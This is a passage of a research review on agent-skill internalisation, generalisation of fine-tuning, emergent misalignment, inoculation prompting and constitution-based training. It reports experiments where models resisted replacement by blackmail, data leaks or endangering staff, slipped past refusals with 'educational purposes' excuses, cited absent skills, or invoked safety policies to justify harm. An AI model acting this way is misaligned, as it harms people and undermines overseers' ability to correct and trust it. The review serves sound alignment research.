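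To test this, Liu and colleagues stopped 348 recorded sessions just before the agent loaded a general skill, and had each model continue without it for up to three rounds. Claude scored the results from 1 to 5. They stopped another 228 sessions just before the agent loaded a task-specific skill and checked whether the model's next action was to load one. The "mixed" models in the table were trained on one intact session for every four edited ones, so their training data also included examples of agents loading task-specific skills.

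| Model and training | Change in quality score | Loaded a task-specific skill (%) | Tried to load a skill in the general test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | – | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| 8B, skill text left in | +0.42 (16.4%) | – | 44.5 |
| 8B, edited sessions only | +1.23 (54.4%) | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| 8B, mixed | +1.00 (42.8%) | 52.6 | 19.5 |
| 72B, before training | – | 65.4 | 33.6 |
| 72B, skill text left in | −0.37 (−11.7%) | – | 59.5 |
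| 72B, edited sessions only | +0.45 (16.0%) | 7.0 | 0.9 |
| 72B, mixed | +0.22 (7.3%) | 65.8 | 30.2 |

According to its abstract, SkillCore produced gains of 54.4% and 24.8% while preserving the use of task-specific skills, but no single model in the results achieved either gain and preserved that use. The 8B model trained only on edited sessions improved by 54.4% but largely stopped loading task-specific skills. A 72B model trained on a larger set of edited sessions improved by 24.8%. The mixed models kept loading skills and improved by 42.8% and 7.3%.

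Losing that habit matters because a model can't work out the instructions for private software from general experience. The 8B model trained on edited sessions had mostly stopped looking for skills, but when it did load one, it chose the right one 93.3% of the time. Mixing in intact sessions restored the habit, but the model also went back to trying to load general skills it was supposed to have absorbed.

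It is less clear that the models internalised particular skills. About 40% of the task-skill pairs in the general test used skills absent from the training data. On these, the 8B model trained on edited sessions beat its original version 82.2% of the time, close to its overall rate of 82.8%. Liu and colleagues treat this as transfer to new skills. But since the model improved nearly as much on skills it was never taught, it may simply have learned from 10,000 good examples to work more carefully.

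Models trained on the same sessions, but with the skill text left in, improved much less or got worse, which partly answers this objection. However, these models often tried to load a skill that the test didn't provide, which would have used up one of their three rounds. Claude also chose and edited the training sessions and judged the results, so the scores may partly reflect its taste.

### Copying only the help that worked

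A skill can also mislead the model that uses it. Training the model to copy everything it does with the skill would then teach it the resulting mistakes. SIRI and MDSkill try to prevent this by comparing attempts made with and without skills.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SIRI*, first train a model without skills. The model then writes skills from its own successful attempts, and the software retires any that persistently lower its success rate. In the last phase, the model learns to produce the actions from skill-guided attempts when it sees only the ordinary prompt. Each action gets the weight

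$$w = \begin{cases} \max(A, 0) \,/\, \bar{A}_{+} & \text{if } \bar{R}_{\text{skill}} > \bar{R}_{\text{plain}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *A* is the action's advantage, *Ā*₊ the average of the positive advantages in the batch, and the two *R̄* terms the average rewards with and without skills on the same task. If three of four guided attempts succeed and only one of four unguided attempts does, the model copies the good actions from the guided ones. If the numbers are reversed, it copies nothing. It never copies the reasoning text, which might refer to a skill that won't be there later.

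The results on WebShop, a simulated online shop, come close to the full test for internalisation. Reinforcement learning without skills reached a success rate of 72.8%. Before the last phase, SIRI's model scored 80.5% with its skills and 71.9% without them, so the benefit still depended on having the skills in context. After the last phase, it scored 81.3% without them. The final model had also trained for longer, which could explain part of the increase.

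In an early experiment in *MDSkill*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained either the unguided model to match the skill-guided one or the skill-guided model to match the unguided one. The second method worked better, even for the model's performance without skills, because many skill-guided attempts were unreliable examples.

MDSkill is based on the suspicion that when a skill contains several kinds of advice, it is hard to tell which part helped. It therefore has the model write three kinds of skill. For the task of cleaning a kettle and putting it on the stove, one skill covers finding out where the kettle is and whether it is dirty, another gives the order of the steps, and a third covers checking that there is a sink before cleaning. The model makes eight attempts at each task: four without skills, one with each kind, and one with all three. The unguided model learns from a guided success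 only if the guided attempts succeeded more often than the unguided ones. For the smallest model, all four unguided attempts must also have failed. Otherwise, successful unguided attempts serve as examples for failed guided ones.

With a 1.7B model, this raised success on household tasks to 93.8%, compared with 80.5% for reinforcement learning without skills. On WebShop, it raised success from 45.3% to 82.8%. The amount of copying mattered. Increasing its weight from 0.2 to 0.5 lowered the household score to 79.7%, slightly below the 81.3% reached with no copying. The method had little or no advantage on search questions, which depend more on finding and understanding evidence than on repeating a procedure.

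### Who wrote the skills

People wrote few, if any, of the skills in these experiments.

| Method | Author of the skills |
|---|---|
| SkillRL | OpenAI's o3 model |
| SKILL0 | Began with SkillRL's library |
| SkillCore | Not stated; the skills came from real users' sessions |
| SIRI | The model in training |
| MDSkill | The model in training |

The evidence about internalising human expertise is therefore indirect. None of the training methods depends on who wrote the text, so in principle they could use skills written by experts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) gives examples of what such skills might contain, including doctors' treatment procedures and engineers' methods for finding faults. But experts may leave out steps that seem obvious to them, which was a problem when models learned from worked solutions written by humans. Models also learn more easily from summaries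 of their own successes, because these describe things they can already do at least some of the time.

An expert's skill could be more valuable on tasks where the model never succeeds alone. *SkillScaffold* (2026) found that adding selected skills raised the success rate by 21.1 points on training tasks where every unaided attempt had failed. Later in training, the model also did much better without skills on tasks where they had helped at first, gaining 29.6 points on household tasks. But the model had kept practising these tasks, so the gain could come from memorised cases or ordinary practice.

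The skill author's ability may matter less by the end of training than at the start. When He and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write SIRI's skills, the model being trained improved faster at first than when it wrote its own, but finished at about the same level. This was only one experiment, set in an online shop where the model could discover good strategies by itself. To test human authorship directly, researchers could train copies of one model on the same professional tasks, some with expert-written skills and others with model-written skills, then remove the skill text and compare the copies on new cases.

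### What a developer loses with the text

Moving a skill into the weights saves context and removes the risk that the agent won't find the file. On WebShop, the 3B SKILL0 model used about 940 tokens per step with skills and 490 without, and did slightly better without them. But *SoK* notes that people can audit a written skill before an agent uses it, and that it is easier to hold someone accountable for it. If the blood test skill contains the wrong conversion factor, a chemist can find the line and correct it, but once the model has internalised the mistake, the chemist can discover it only from the model's behaviour, and correcting it takes more training.

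References to a skill in a model's reasoning may not show whether the model had that skill in its context. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on skill-guided work sometimes cited skills or named policies that were not in their context. In two of the three cases that people confirmed, the model still completed the task. An auditor who read only the reasoning trace could conclude that the agent had consulted a current, approved document when it had no document.

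A record of which files the agent opened would settle that question, though it wouldn't show that the agent followed them. For internalised skills, a developer can keep the original text as a record of what the training was meant to teach, and repeat the tests on each new model with and without that text. A developer can also store each skill in its own adapter and remove or replace it without retraining the whole model, although nobody can read an adapter like a file.

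A model can benefit from training and still keep its skills as text. *ReSkill* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model while Claude 4.5 Sonnet revises its skills, and tests each new version of the skills against the old one during the same training. The skills remain readable files that the agent uses after training. In household settings not seen in training, the 4B model succeeded 89.6% of the time, compared with 82.1% for SkillRL and 75.9% for ordinary GRPO. The trained model could also use newly written skills in a science game without further training.

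Some procedures also change too often to be good candidates for internalisation. Suppose a hospital decides that staff must flag every blood test result without a unit, instead of inferring the unit from the value. If the procedure is in a skill file, someone can edit that step the same afternoon. A model that has internalised the old step might keep inferring units even with the new instructions in its context. The studies of SKILL0, SkillCore, SIRI and MDSkill did not test what happens when a later version of a skill contradicts the one used in training.

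## How far a lesson spreads beyond the cases taught

Training a model on blood test results from four hospitals can also affect how it handles other data and tasks. It may convert units correctly in a fifth hospital's data, a new problem of the same type. It may start checking units in other domains, such as chemistry or engineering. Its general conduct may also change, so that it becomes more careful or more careless in everything it does. Researchers call all three generalisation, but training that spreads well in one of these ways can spread badly in another.

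A lesson can spread too little or too much. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to navigate a city using compass directions. When it had to answer "left" or "right" instead, it chose correctly only 1.3% of the time. A lesson spread too far when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model in 2025 to write insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

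### Does imitation memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

"SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes", the title of a paper by Chu and colleagues, has become a common summary of how supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) differ. The evidence comes from two tasks whose rules the researchers could change. In a card game, the model had to combine four card values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, training used compass directions, while the test used left and right turns. The prompt always stated the current rule, so a model that had learned the underlying task could have adapted.

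The team first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, then continued with either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The table shows percentage accuracy under the changed rules.

| Task | Starting model | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
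| Navigation from images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

More imitation made the model worse in every case, and reinforcement learning made it better. In the card game, though, reinforcement learning gained only about three points, so its main advantage there was that it did no damage. Reinforcement learning also let the model revise an answer after feedback from an automatic checker, and Chu and colleagues found that more chances to revise improved generalisation. The initial fine-tuning still helped because it gave the model a stable answer format for reinforcement learning to build on.

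Kong and colleagues offered an explanation in June 2026. In their account, a worked solution combines operations, such as reversing a string, with decisions about which earlier result to use next. Examples tend to show each operation in the same surroundings, so a model can reproduce whole solutions without learning to use the parts separately. Reinforcement learning produces variations and favours those that succeed. Suppose a certain move appears in a share *p* of the model's attempts, and that attempts with the move succeed more often than attempts without it by a margin Δ. If *s* is the overall success rate, the move's share of the successful attempts exceeds *p* by

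$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta}{s}$$

Suppose the share of attempts that include the move, *p*, is 20%. If half of those attempts succeed and only 10% of the others do, the overall success rate, *s*, is 18%, and about 56% of the successes include the move. Reinforcing the successes therefore makes the move more common. If the model never makes the move, there is nothing to reinforce, so examples have to introduce it first.

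In one study's string puzzles, fine-tuning alone gave 83% accuracy on familiar chains of three operations and 22% on new ones. Adding reinforcement learning raised these scores to 98% and 55%. Practising whole chains helped more than practising single operations. On new chains of four operations, a fine-tuned model scored 4.8%. It reached 14.8% after practising single operations and 42.6% after practising chains of three.

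### Giving imitation better examples

If reinforcement learning generalises because it exposes a model to more variety, imitation might do as well with examples that are varied enough. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and evaluated it on 12 sets of other questions. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and imitating one correct solution per problem did less well.

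But reinforcement learning had used eight attempts at each problem, which gave the model far more text to learn from. When Hou and colleagues fine-tuned on the same number of attempts, about 138,000, imitation generalised as well as reinforcement learning, even though about 98,000 of them had wrong answers. A mix of 90% text from the reinforcement-trained model and 10% from a larger model did better still. The researchers attribute this to uncommon solution methods. They had a language model sort the attempts into 138 methods, and the larger datasets covered more of the rare ones.

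This is good evidence that imitation can do more than memorise, but weaker evidence that developers could do without reinforcement learning, because it had produced most of the best examples. Part of the original gap may come from the format of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, the model that imitated only the larger model scored 1.1%, although random guessing among ten options would score about 10%. The scoring program probably couldn't find the answers in the model's responses.

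The length of training also affects how far a lesson spreads. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long reasoning traces from a larger Qwen model. After one pass through the data, the model's scores outside mathematics had risen only a little or had fallen, which fits the title of Chu and colleagues' paper. With more passes, most of these scores rose above their original level. The table shows accuracy in per cent after eight passes with each of four kinds of training data.

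| Training data | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Machine-written solutions with long traces | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the traces | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Human-written solutions to the same problems | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
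| Countdown number puzzles with long traces | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The human-written solutions were short, uneven in quality and sometimes missing steps. Training on them made the model worse in all four areas, and much worse at programming. Countdown involves only simple arithmetic, but training on its traces made the model better at programming and science, presumably because they showed it how to try an approach, check it and go back. Such traces only help a model that already has some ability, since a version with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse.

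Ren and colleagues also compared imitation with GRPO on the same problems. Imitation did better on all five reasoning tests, but the two methods used different amounts of computing power. For models that handle images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the gap between the two kinds of training largely to data, and filters the examples to try to reduce it. Imitation seems to produce memorising rather than generalising mainly when training is short and the examples are narrow.

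### Why on-policy training forgets less

Learning a new task can also damage abilities the model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated tasks. They trained dozens of versions to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning hardly changed scores on the unrelated tasks, but fine-tuning lowered them sharply as the model improved on the new task, especially when that task was mathematics.

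Their explanation is that most tasks have many good solutions, and on-policy training finds those closest to what the model already does. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 30% of attempts and by method B in 10%, and fails in the rest. If it trains only on its own successes, it moves towards using A 75% of the time and B 25%, which preserves the original ratio. If it imitates an expert who always uses B, it moves towards using B every time. Both results solve the problem every time, but the expert's method is further from the original model, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of ln 10 (about 2.30), compared with ln 2.5 (about 0.92) for the model's own mixture. That mixture has the smallest divergence of any way of always succeeding.

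Shenfeld and colleagues found that divergence on the new task alone predicted how much a model forgot. A curve based on it accounted for 96% of the variation in a small image-recognition task and 71% in the language models. (These figures use the divergence calculated in the opposite direction, which predicted forgetting slightly better in the image task.)

Unlike fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains on text the model wrote itself and also learns from failed attempts, so the researchers tested these two differences separately. Training only on the model's own correct attempts caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. An off-policy method that also learned from wrong answers caused about as much as fine-tuning. The difference in forgetting therefore came from the source of the text. In the image task, the team could calculate which correct labels were closest to the original model's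 predictions, and fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

This suggests that corrections have an advantage over demonstrations, though Shenfeld and colleagues did not test this. A correction that keeps most of the model's attempt should shift the model's probabilities less than an expert's fresh solution would. But on-policy text doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its abilities. After training on its own successful attempts at airline tasks, Kongsilp's customer-service model lost most of its ability at telecom tasks.

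### Narrow training that changes general conduct

Even training on correct solutions can change how a model handles harmful requests. Ren and colleagues found that models complied with more of them after training on long mathematics traces. The models often gave a warning, then a justification such as "for educational purposes", and then the harmful details. A simple check found such justifications in 67.3% of responses, compared with 31.0% after training on the same solutions without traces and 6.3% before training. The traces may have taught the models to keep looking for a way past obstacles, including their own refusals.

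Emergent misalignment is a more extreme change, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. The standard case is an experiment that fine-tuned models on insecure code. Its most informative control used nearly the same code but presented it as material for a security course. As *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out, most of the broad misalignment then disappeared, so the code alone could not have caused it.

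The leading explanation is that pre-training gives a model many characters, or personas, to imitate, and that bad examples make a malicious one more likely. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this with an experiment on the network's internal activity. Its researchers found a pattern of activity, present before fine-tuning, that seemed to carry the misaligned persona. Blocking it during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model with no bad training produced up to 45.4%. The effect varies a good deal from question to question, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) stress in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

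Training on false answers about harmless subjects can also make a model misaligned on unrelated questions. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. They asked the model itself for wrong answers, had it make them progressively worse, and sorted them by how wrong they were. After training on the mildest mathematical errors, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the worst errors, which were close to nonsense. Its general abilities barely declined.

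The damage was greatest where the model's own predictions most strongly favoured the true answer. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained separate copies of the model, each on a single false claim about one of 12 recent events. They used a small classifier on the network's internal activity to estimate how strongly each copy still represented the true version as true. All the copies asserted the false version, but those that represented the true version more strongly tended to be more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 when one exception was excluded.

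### Putting the reason in the training prompt

The security-course result suggests a way to limit this kind of spread. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model. In one demonstration, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model almost never used Spanish but still often wrote in capitals.

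This works because fine-tuning changes a model little when the model already assigns the training text a high probability. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish answer from 1% to 95%, training on Spanish answers has little left to change.

The same approach also reduces emergent misalignment. When Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts, models still learned to write insecure code but showed far less misalignment elsewhere. Training on examples of odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, had also made models misaligned, and the instruction reduced that too. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the bad behaviour didn't have this effect.

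One of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' results only appears to conflict with this. They generated some of their false examples by telling a model to assert the claim and never admit it was false. They removed these instructions before training, so nothing in the training prompt explained the false answers. Training on these examples caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 claims than training on examples from a detailed story in which the claim was true. The story gave the model surrounding facts that fitted the claim, and the model usually came to represent the claim as true.

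Filters would not have caught the more damaging examples. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any of these datasets, and a language model judging harm flagged at most 1.2%.

Inoculation can also hide a problem instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models looked safe on standard questions but became misaligned when a prompt resembled the inoculation instruction. Even an instruction with the opposite meaning could have this effect. Using on-policy examples or examples with reasoning traces reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same weakness in a variant that uses an invented word as the label. Saying that the label did not apply often still triggered the behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts are most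 likely to bring the behaviour back when they put the network into a state close to the one the inoculation instruction produces.

Adding good data has a similar limit. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as Python text, which resembled the code in training. Training on up to 10,000 good examples after the bad ones did not reliably remove the effect either.

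### Careless corrections from people

These results give some reason to worry about careless human corrections, but not about every mistake. In Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' experiments, the mildest errors had little effect on conduct, even when they made up the whole dataset. A tutor who occasionally adds up a list of primes wrongly is more likely to damage the model's arithmetic than its honesty. A large batch of corrections that the model can easily recognise as false is a more serious risk, and mixing it with good data may make the harm harder to find without reducing it.

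A developer could have a second person check corrections to which the model assigns a very low probability. This would catch many mistakes, but it would also flag the most valuable corrections, where the person is right and the model is wrong. Training the model only to repeat an answer that its other predictions contradict may be a poor way to teach even a true fact. A correction that explains why the fact is true gives the model more to connect it with.

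The evidence about human-written examples is indirect, because models wrote most of the bad examples in this research. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did test human writing. They searched a million web documents for text associated with the misaligned personas and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers based on the same content did. The format may explain this difference better than the author does, since the questions and answers showed an assistant behaving badly, while the documents mostly described other characters. Human corrections usually become examples of an assistant's replies, so they may carry more of this risk than ordinary human writing.

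### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

In inoculation, developers give a reason for bad behaviour so that a model learns less from it, but they can also give reasons for good behaviour so that the model learns more.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment (Guan and colleagues, 2024) starts with a written safety specification. A model receives a request with the relevant rules, reasons about how they apply, and answers. Another model, which can also see the rules, selects the good responses. The developers then remove the rules from the prompt and fine-tune the model on these responses, including the reasoning, so it has to recall the rules. Reinforcement learning follows, with rewards from a judge that has the specification. This resembles internalising a skill, with people writing the rules and models writing the reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial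 Models* (2026) notes that the method has improved behaviour in safety situations unlike those in training.

Anthropic's constitution describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude and gives the reasons. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic uses the constitution in training. A model first learns from machine-written documents about the constitution and from stories about AI systems that behave well. It then learns from conversations that follow the constitution, and finally goes through reinforcement learning in varied situations.

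They also tested whether showing the reasons for a behaviour adds anything to showing the behaviour itself. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different examples, then measured how often each copy gave in when a fictional situation tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Amount of text (millions of tokens) | Misaligned (%) |
|---|---|---|
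| None | – | 22 |
| Resists a similar temptation | 30 | 15 |
| Resists it and discusses the ethics | about 29 | about 3 |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 | about 1 |
| Advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 | about 1 |

The model resisted temptation in every example, so its behaviour was much the same with and without the ethical discussion. The researchers prompted the discussion with extra instructions, such as a reminder to be open about uncertainty, and deleted those instructions before training. The instructions could have improved the responses in general, so the examples may have differed in other ways too. The model gave its reasons in the reply to the user, not in a separate reasoning trace.

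Kutasov and colleagues also report that training on aligned responses reduced misalignment more when the prompt told the model to be ruthless. This is the reverse of inoculation, because the instruction made good behaviour less likely and training had to change the model more to produce it.

The advice examples are the more convincing test of spread because they differ most from the situations used to measure the result. In them, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only offers advice. They also worked better than training on temptations in a broader automated assessment of the model's conduct. Training on temptations lowered the misalignment score on similar temptations but did less for conduct elsewhere, so it could make a model look safer than it was. The most important step in making the advice examples was having Claude rewrite each response with the relevant part of the constitution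 in view. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

In another test, training on stories and documents about the constitution reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the texts weren't about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. People wrote the constitution, but models wrote nearly all of the training text.

### The same examples with different reasons

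The reasons a model is given for a behavior can change how it generalizes from examples of that behavior. In a small experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on identical conversations in which an assistant stated its cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Beforehand, one copy had been trained on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

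The same method reduced serious misconduct. Li and colleagues wrote a specification about self-preservation that explained, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. They then trained models on documents about the specification, followed by short conversations that adhered to it. In the test, the models worked as a company's email agent and discovered that the company might replace them. They could protect themselves by leaking data or endangering an employee. The table shows how often the models acted harmfully.

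| Training | Qwen2.5-32B (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68 | 54 |
| Conversations with reasoning traces, as in deliberative alignment | 48 | 14 |
| Documents explaining the specification, then conversations | 5 | 7 |

The comparison covers only the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment, not the reinforcement learning. Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents when it trained on far more conversations with reasoning traces, so the documents may do more to reduce the number of examples needed than to raise the limit of what training can achieve. The agent's situation was new to the models, but the documents were about self-preservation, so the test required a smaller generalization than the one from cheese to fashion.

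### Reciting reasons or acting on them

A model might learn to recite good reasons that don't affect what it does, just as it can write a reasoning trace that omits the real cause of its answer. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful examples and found that some of the resulting models identified themselves as aligned AI systems even though they acted harmfully. Other models that acted harmfully reported that they were misaligned.

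Kutasov and colleagues found a milder gap in their own models. After training on the constitution, a model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Reinforcement learning also improved the models' recall of the constitution without improving their answers to open-ended questions about values.

Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to answer open-ended questions better and blackmail less. This correlation is limited evidence that learning the constitution improved their conduct, because the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved recall and conduct separately. The fall in blackmail is better evidence that the training spread beyond the cases taught, since a model that could only recite the constitution would not be expected to behave differently in a situation the documents never mentioned.

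In the cheese experiment, models trained only on the documents showed the intended values less strongly than models also trained on the conversations. If the models were only repeating the documents, training on cheese preferences should have added little.

Explaining the reasons for rules can also affect how a model uses the rules it cites. Li and colleagues wrote three versions of a specification with the same five rules. The first had only the rules, the second explained the values behind each rule, and the third split the rules into many detailed ones and was as long as the second. Some models trained on the bare rules cited their own safety policies to justify harmful actions. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. Both longer versions also reduced harmful actions, so detail helped even without reasons, but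 explanations were better at preventing this misuse of the rules.
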